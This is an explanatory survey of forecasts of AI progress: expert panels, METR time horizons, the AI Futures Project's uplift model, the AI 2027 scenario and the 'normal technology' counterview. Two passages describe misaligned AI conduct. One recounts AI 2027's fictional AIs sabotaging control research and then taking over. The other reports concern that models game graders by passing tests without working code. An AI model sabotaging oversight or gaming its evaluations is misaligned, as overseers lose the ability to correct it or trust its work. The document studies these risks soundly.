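# Disagreement about AI progress over the next five to ten years, and the value of predictions on the record

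## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is scored

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) predict, with dates, what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and how that will affect economies and societies. Researchers, companies, professional forecasters and amateurs all publish them. They answer surveys, trade on prediction markets, build mathematical models of progress, or just write down what they believe. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Informed people disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

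### How far apart the dates are

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If AGI does arrive, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

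In June 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a median of 2034 in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. In November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecast much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto the same month that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The magazine calls dates that early an outlier. Most people who worry about such risks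 still think in terms of a few years.

These numbers are hard to compare directly because LEAP's 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, while Alexander's 2034 is unconditional. Multiplying the 80% chance of AGI this century by the 50% chance that it then arrives by 2050 gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though multiplying a panel's medians is a rough method that is adequate here. The year by which the median expert thinks AGI is more likely than not is therefore between 2050 and 2065. Accounting for LEAP's condition makes the gap between Alexander and the panel wider than the headline years suggest.

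### What counts as AGI

The disagreement over AGI dates is also narrower than it looks, because forecasters are not dating the same thing. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. The benchmark is human performance in 2025. Strictly, the forecast is for when more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists, so it includes the time needed to persuade them.

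Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. His definition sets no price limit and doesn't require AI to match the top tenth of each profession. It also doesn't require a commercial release, which he counts as part of the technology's later spread. An unreleased model that did 90% of those jobs about as well as the average employee, at twenty times the wage, would be AGI by his definition but would fail several parts of LEAP's test. One person could therefore accept both forecast dates without contradiction.

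It is hard to say how much of the sixteen years between them comes from wording, but wording can make a large difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years, even though the two questions sound almost the same.

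Still, differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. LEAP asked all its groups, in the same words, when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

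Confusion also arises when people don't distinguish between what AI can do, how far people have adopted it, and what it has done to the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. Alexander forecasts each step separately. He calls the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them the "diffusion gap", and gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. He thinks the time from AGI to AI that is plainly smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields will probably be shorter, about four years at the median. He therefore expects superhuman AI before AI has taken over ordinary office work, so we can infer little about employment in 2034 from his 2034 date.

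Some LEAP experts seem to expect enormous effects from systems that fall short of LEAP's definition of AGI. On a scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, the experts gave on average a 24% chance that AI will rank with agriculture by 2040 and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans, for a total of 35%. Their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is imperfect because it mixes averages with medians.

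Christiano writes about takeover, which is another event. Zvi Mowshowitz lists several things that people date when they give "timelines" in *Quickly, There's No Time*, from the first system with some particular capability to the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

### How the dates have moved

The predicted dates have moved much closer over several years. The community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's criteria for AGI are less demanding than many others. The date in the researchers' survey moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 editions. A crowd's forecast can change because different people are taking part, so a person revising their own published date is better evidence of a changed mind.

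Most of these forecasters brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024, but during 2025 several prominent ones pushed theirs back, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The direction reversed again in early 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

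The largest jump came in November, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace. Lifland's median forecast for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" moved from about 2030 to 2027. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, the group's most aggressive model had given a probability of less than 4% to an AI-driven speedup as large as the one Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report. Mowshowitz moved less after reading the report, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought that some people were overreacting.

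### What makes a prediction testable

A prediction is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A forecast about AI therefore needs a date, a measurable quantity, written rules (the resolution criteria) for deciding whether the event happened, and a probability. If there is no date, someone who believes the forecast can always wait another year. A claim with no probability, such as "AI may soon replace programmers", is compatible with anything that happens to programmers.

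In the comments under Alexander's post at Astral Codex Ten, one reader objected that if AGI came by 2027, employment in knowledge fields "should be collapsing" by the end of that year. This is hard to score because it doesn't specify how many lost jobs make a collapse, or in which fields. Another reader asked whether unemployment among college graduates, about 3% at the time, would be above 20% on December 31, 2027. This is far better, but it still needs a named statistic and a probability. A version that leaves little room for argument afterwards might read: "There is a 5% chance that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' unemployment rate for people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree, as first published for December 2027, exceeds 20%."

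Alexander's 25% for 2027 was about capability, but the sharper claim about unemployment tests adoption. Other readers pointed out at once that companies take years to adopt a technology, so graduates could keep their jobs well after a lab had built AGI.

### Probabilities and scores

A forecast of a date is a spread of probabilities over many dates. Its median is the date that the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after. A group's median is the middle answer among its members. LEAP's 2050 is a median in both senses, because it is the middle answer when each expert gives their own median year. An interval shows how unsure the forecaster is. The LEAP experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, again if it comes this century, while Alexander gives the same chances for 2027 and 2045. The two ranges overlap between 2039 and 2045, which the medians alone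 don't show. The single most likely scenario can also be well before or after the median. Alexander's has AGI in 2031, three years before his median, because he thinks it could come much later than that but not much earlier.

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them occur. Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. Someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

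The usual measure of accuracy, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards calibration and also rewards a forecaster for telling one case from another. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower score is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Suppose one person gives an event 80%, another gives it 30%, and it happens. The first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If it had not happened, they would have scored 0.64 and 0.09. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

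Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30% has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If the same person reports 80% to sound bold, the expected score is worse, at 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.46. In general, misreporting a belief adds the square of the difference between the reported and believed probabilities to the expected score, here 0.5² = 0.25.

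The 0.49 doesn't prove that the 30% forecaster was wrong. Events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten, so someone who knew the odds exactly would still score 0.49 that often. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but a series of outcomes can be evidence against other forecasts too. If a forecaster gives 30% to ten unrelated events and seven or more happen, something is probably wrong, because if 30% were correct for each event, that would happen only about once in a hundred tries.

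Predictions about AI are often related, which makes a forecaster's record harder to judge. If models improve faster than expected, forecasts about coding, mathematics and company revenue may all be wrong for the same reason, and ten such misses should count more like one miss than ten. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasters have to build their records on smaller questions that resolve sooner.

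### Benchmarks and the time horizon

Many of those smaller questions use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known scoring for comparing AI systems. Benchmarks make questions easy to resolve, but they stop being useful once scores reach the ceiling. Sarma and colleagues report that this often happens to leading benchmarks within two years of release. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues, introduced METR's "time horizon", an attempt at a scale with a higher ceiling.

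METR first pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and times them. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the time that a human needs, the curve has the form

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × ln *t*

where *a* and *b* are numbers estimated for each AI system. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon, where the curve crosses 80%, is always shorter.

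METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* clarifies the term "time horizon", which is easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. That person is more like a new contractor than an employee who knows the project. The AI's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

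The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By April 2026, Kokotajlo estimated the current doubling time at four months and Lifland at four and a half. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. LEAP had just asked its panelists, when the record was 1.5 hours, how high the 80% horizon would get by the end of the year, and the median expert had said 3.4 hours. Most of the expected rise had happened before the survey closed. METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

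Stronger models have appeared since. On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure." The update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. Exponential gains continued on some capabilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

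ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, an error of that size shifts the date of any given horizon by about five months. That could easily decide a bet, but it matters little when one forecast is 2030 and another is 2050. Tenfold increases in the time horizon also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to thirty was much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours.

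The bigger doubt is whether a horizon measured on METR's tasks applies to work outside the test. Those tasks are self-contained, and a computer can grade them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rise is fast, but 46% is well below what an 80% horizon of three hours would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as evidence that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that neither model met the standard for an employee on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, although they top its index of capabilities.

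Converting a time horizon into a date for AGI, or for any other large milestone, requires an assumption about how long a horizon is long enough. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought was needed to automate coding from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that automating coding necessarily corresponded to any finite horizon. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up engineers at AI companies.

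## The case that AI will soon automate AI research

Most people who expect very fast progress argue that AI will speed up its own development. AI research is largely software work. Researchers have an idea, write code to test it, run the experiment on expensive chips and decide what to try next. AI systems already write much of the code. If they keep improving, they will write all of it, and later they will also choose the experiments and interpret the results. Progress will then depend much less on how many skilled people a company can hire, and each generation of AI will help build the next one sooner. AI companies are trying to make this happen. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was an "internal goal", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

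The argument can hold even if today's methods aren't good enough for everything. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo takes two weaknesses of current AI seriously: it learns little from experience after training, and it needs far more data than people do. He still thinks that much larger versions of current systems could plausibly automate all or nearly all of AI research, and that the faster research would soon produce any missing methods. Showing that AI lacks some human ability therefore answers his argument only if AI research needs that ability.

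Automating the coding alone would speed up research less than one might expect. In a July note on researchers at Anthropic, METR (2026) used a standard formula from economics:

*U* = *M*^*β*

Here *M* is the factor by which code output rises, *β* is the share of researchers' time spent coding, and *U* is the resulting speedup of research, on the pessimistic assumption that AI helps with nothing else. If researchers spend half their time coding and produce eight times as much code, research speeds up by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. With twenty times as much code, the factor is only about 4.5. For AI progress to accelerate itself strongly, AI also has to do the rest of researchers' work.

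### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known version of the argument is a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025. As Lifland retold the plot in a podcast interview (AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*), by early 2026 OpenBrain's AIs make its software research go 1.5 times as fast as humans alone could manage. In early 2027 they come close to fully automating coding, and China steals the model, which cuts the American lead to a few months. Over the rest of that year, the AIs improve themselves until they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

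Meanwhile, staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging research meant to keep them under control. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, it votes against slowing down, and the AIs build successors that share their goals, take charge of companies, governments and a fast-growing robot industry, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, the company pauses long enough to switch to a safer design, and it works. Lifland says the authors tried to write a happy ending that depended less on luck but couldn't make one realistic.

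When they published, none of the authors thought superhuman AI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027, though they still considered 2027 the single most likely year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the project, that the other authors had later medians, and that readers might think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland recalled that details such as the AIs' exact goals were less likely still, at perhaps 10% or 20%. He also told AXRP that the numerical timelines forecast published with the story mainly explained the authors' reasoning, and that they didn't derive the plot from it. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

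### Turning a speedup into a date

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published what they considered the best simple model for dating the first big step, which they call Automated Coder. An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model works with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI help speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the authors subtract 1 and assume that what remains doubles at a steady rate. If *u* is the uplift today, *A* the uplift at Automated Coder and *D* the doubling time in months, then

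months to Automated Coder = *D* × log₂[(*A* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and 20x at Automated Coder. The quantity (uplift − 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. On the way, uplift reaches 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028, and Automated Coder arrives that May. Other inputs give other dates:

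| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at Automated Coder | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

Each of these alternative inputs has a basis. A METR study found uplifts between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected to benefit from AI were less willing to take part. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4x. The project's full model gives 32x as the median uplift at Automated Coder.

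The doubling time has the weakest support. The AI Futures Project compared two surveys of Anthropic employees, taken about seven months apart, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x. Taken literally, that implies a doubling time of two months. The project lengthened it to 3.5 months because the newer model was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. The comparison was rough even before these adjustments, because the first survey figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

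The forecast date doesn't move much even if the estimate of today's uplift is wrong. Lowering that estimate from 2x to 1.2x, which cuts the extra speed (uplift − 1) to a fifth, delays Automated Coder by only a year. For the same formula to give a date of 2040, with the other two inputs unchanged, the extra speed would have to take about 38 months to double. Someone who expects coding to stay unautomated until then should therefore dispute the assumption of steady doubling, or deny that a 20x speedup means the engineers are no longer needed.

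The full model lets the doubling time shrink as AI speeds up its own development. According to a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's post, the model with Kokotajlo's inputs gives a median of October 2027 for Automated Coder when anchored on uplift, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

### Time horizons and revenue

The project combines the uplift method with two other ways of estimating how much "effective compute" it takes to train an Automated Coder. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

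The older method extrapolates METR's time horizon, and the authors now trust it less. They are unsure how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. In December 2025, Kokotajlo couldn't say whether a horizon of one month was enough or 100 years was needed. They also have to decide whether horizons will keep doubling at a steady rate or double faster and faster. The AI Futures Project preferred the accelerating version because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length should, in some sense, have an infinite horizon. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to steady doubling delayed the forecast for Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Steady doubling at the faster recent rate, about every four months, gave a forecast of 2030.

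The authors are less unsure what level of uplift would mean AI research is automated than what time horizon would, and they think growth toward that level is closer to exponential. But uplift is harder to measure than time horizons.

The revenue method relates the leading AI company's annualized revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The authors extend this curve to the revenue they guess would correspond to an Automated Coder. They expect growth to slow, so they start from five- to sevenfold growth a year instead of Anthropic's recent tenfold. Revenue is an indirect measure of ability, because a company can earn more by devoting more of its chips to serving customers. Commenters under the post added that adoption could raise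 revenue without any gain in capability, and that competition could hold revenue down even as models improved.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date. The agreement is some reassurance, but less than three independent measurements would give, because the same people guessed the inputs to each method. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may have been biased anyway. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before setting his inputs. Kokotajlo's fourth check is to compare real progress with AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put the pace at about 65% of the scenario's, and later at about 75%, which would mean an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

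### From Automated Coder to superintelligence

Once AI does all the coding, a company can write more experiments than it has chips to run. Faster coding then helps less and less, and choosing good experiments and learning from them matters most. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste. The second stage of its model lasts until AI matches the best human researcher's taste and so becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher. The third stage runs to superintelligence, which the project defines as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. On the way, it becomes a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which at least equals the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's dates for AGI refer to this milestone.

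How long the third stage takes depends on two opposing effects. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but good ideas get harder to find. Suppose that the first doubling of research speed takes *T* months, and that each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before. The total time is then

*T* × (1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + …)

If *b* is 0.7, this adds up to only 3.3 × *T*, however many doublings there are, so research speed would shoot up until something else limited it. If *b* is 1.2, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last and the sum grows without limit, so improving taste can't produce an explosion on its own. The model behind AI 2027 used about 0.7. In the redesigned model of December 2025, *b* is 1.2 in the median case, but below 1 in 38% of simulations and below 0.7 in 17%.

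Superintelligence can still arrive when *b* is above 1, because companies keep adding chips. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would within three years. An August update to the forecasting model added the time needed to train a new AI model before a company can benefit from its own discoveries, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Kokotajlo trusts the takeoff part of the forecasting model less than the part about coding. Researchers are only beginning to measure research taste. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

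This loop also makes mistakes in training more dangerous. Much current training automatically scores a model's work and strengthens whatever behavior scored well. Forbes Australia reported that Christiano, speaking in Toronto, worried that this training rewards high scores instead of actual help, and that models are learning to game the grading. A coding model might, for example, get a program past its tests without making it work. If such a model designs and trains its successor, people may have no reliable way to notice what went wrong. Gaming the grading could also slow the loop, since a company that can't trust AI's work has to pay people to check it. In August, Halstead thought it plausible that AI's judgment and alignment would hold back automated coding even as its technical skill kept growing.

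### Why the forecasts moved later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the changes in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI dates since early 2025. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, to the end of 2029 in August and to December 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's median moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July and 2035 in November.

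Some of the delay came from AI progress itself, which Kokotajlo said in November 2025 was somewhat slower than in AI 2027. But the authors say correcting their model changed their views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's median inputs, the date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much partly capable AI would help. Three other changes each added about a year: slower expected growth in computing power and staff, accounting for the chips needed for experiments, and revised estimates, mostly about time horizons.

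In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reversed course in response to new evidence. They moved Lifland's median for Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his and Kokotajlo's medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier. They cited the faster progress of coding agents and how much people were paying for them. Anthropic's Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion in annualized revenue nine months after its release.

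By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved earlier, to November 2028, according to figures quoted in the comments. But his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 had slipped from 25% to 23%. METR's report on Anthropic's pace then led to the much larger jump in November.

Not everyone who takes the loop seriously shares these dates. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a 2026 interview. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of full automation by that date at a little under 30%, up recently from about 15%.

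In August, the authors also changed what their dates mean. Until then, it was unclear whether the dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. The authors now forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if a law delays the technology by three years, a missed date won't necessarily mean their forecast was wrong.

### Does the shape of the curve decide the answer?

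The most detailed technical criticism came from a computational physicist, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The original model gave about 40% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. It started with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. The horizon *H* after *t* months is then

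*H* = 15 minutes × (1 − 0.1*t* / 4.5)^(−6.6)

When *t* reaches 45 months, the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The starting value of 15 minutes does not affect that date. titotal pointed out that the curve would still produce superhuman coders before the end of 2029 if the horizon started at a nanosecond and had to reach a trillion years. The supposedly exponential alternative also accelerated, because it included a speedup from AI-assisted research. When projected back in time, that speedup implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated the effect of AI tools at 3% to 30%.

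The data weren't enough to determine which curve was right. METR had 11 data points at the time, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. Using six sets of assumptions about which points to trust, titotal got forecasts for the arrival of superhuman coders that ranged from mid-2026 to never.

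Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration, and agreed that a graph they had publicized didn't represent the model's typical output. They also conceded that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary. But they defended acceleration, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. They said the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 was above 10% even without acceleration. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, then amended this to say it plausibly would. Lifland's median moved back two years that July, partly because of corrections to the model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the challenge but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close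 a match with past data. Few forecasts of a new technology would match past data that closely, but titotal's objection to the 45-month curve doesn't depend on such a match.

The switch to uplift in August 2026 addresses part of the criticism, because the shape of the curve matters less when there are fewer doublings to go. Going from Claude Mythos Preview's 3.1-hour horizon to the one-year horizon (2,000 working hours) that Kokotajlo thought sufficient in April takes about 9.3 doublings. These would take 37 months at four months each, but only 25 if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. The 4.25 doublings of uplift would take 21 months at a steady rate and 18 with the same acceleration, so acceleration shortens the time by three months instead of twelve.

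One commenter under the AI Futures Project's post objected that making programmers faster, by any factor, doesn't show that AI can work without them. Someone replied that AI is taking over coding work gradually, so the speedup indicates how close it is to doing all of it.

That answer assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every part of the job. If engineers must keep doing a tenth of their present work by hand, uplift can't exceed 10x, however good the AI is at the rest. The full model assumes there is no such limit. Its share of automated coding tasks follows an S-shaped curve that would level off above 100%, because the authors find it unrealistic that people will always be better at some important coding tasks. Early data won't easily show whether they are right. A standard S-curve that starts at 2x, grows at the same initial rate and levels off at 10x reaches 2.9x in January 2027,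 compared with 3x under steady doubling. In June 2027 it reaches 4.4x instead of 5x, a gap that surveys of engineers could easily miss. The two clearly separate only around November 2027, when the S-curve is at 6x and steady doubling is at 9x.

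## The case that AI will change the economy slowly

AI companies employ a tiny share of the workforce, so even fully automated coding would at first leave most jobs as they were. Many economists and some computer scientists think that AI's abilities may keep growing fast while its effects on work and economic growth take decades, because people and institutions change slowly. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that AI will spread through the economy as those did, and that people can and should stay in control of it.

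In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still think human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

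Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted somewhat on self-improving AI. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that AI improving itself wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI system. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if someone achieved self-improvement. By July 2026, this exception was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote published in the newsletter, Narayanan defended their framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement. He still held that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

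Recent progress has also cast doubt on one of Narayanan and Kapoor's few testable predictions about what AI can do. They predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donors may not think that giving goes against their interests, so this doesn't quite refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the economy doesn't depend on the prediction, because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities improve quickly.

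### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk with the same title as the essay, divides the path from research to economic effects into four stages, each with its own speed limits:

| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
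| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last steps from a model to a useful product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalized software | Economic statistics | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

A high benchmark score is evidence only about the first stage. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. Turning a capable model into a dependable product requires handling many unusual cases that nobody can fully list in advance. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that AI can learn to handle such cases but will often have to do so on real tasks inside real organizations. It then learns no faster than the organization works. His example is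 self-driving cars, which took decades. Cotra asked whether more capable AI might transfer what it learns in areas with plentiful data to areas with little. If it can, the second stage could become much shorter.

The fourth stage usually takes longest. Electric motors existed by the late 1800s, but according to Roots of Progress' *big tech transitions are slow*, they didn't transform factories until about fifty years later. Factories gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the flow of materials, which meant redesigning the whole factory. The IMF (2025) expects a similar pattern with AI, and calls AI's contribution to productivity so far modest.

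Some institutions barely adapt at all. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their guide that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are now obvious. They add that in fields such as law, competition can cancel out the gains from AI. If AI lets both sides of a lawsuit produce twice as many documents, the lawyers are more productive but the court may be no closer to a decision.

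### Why one slow step limits the gain

Suppose that a new drug takes ten years: three to discover, six to test on patients and one for regulators to review. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls to 7.3 years, and the whole process is only 1.37 times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the time goes to work that becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*]

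The speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), which is 1.43 here, however large *s* becomes. Instant discovery would cut the total to seven years, but so would halving the length of the trials without AI. Kapoor and colleagues also use drug trials as an example, and complain that people often stop thinking once they have found the bottleneck. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and regulators could work differently.

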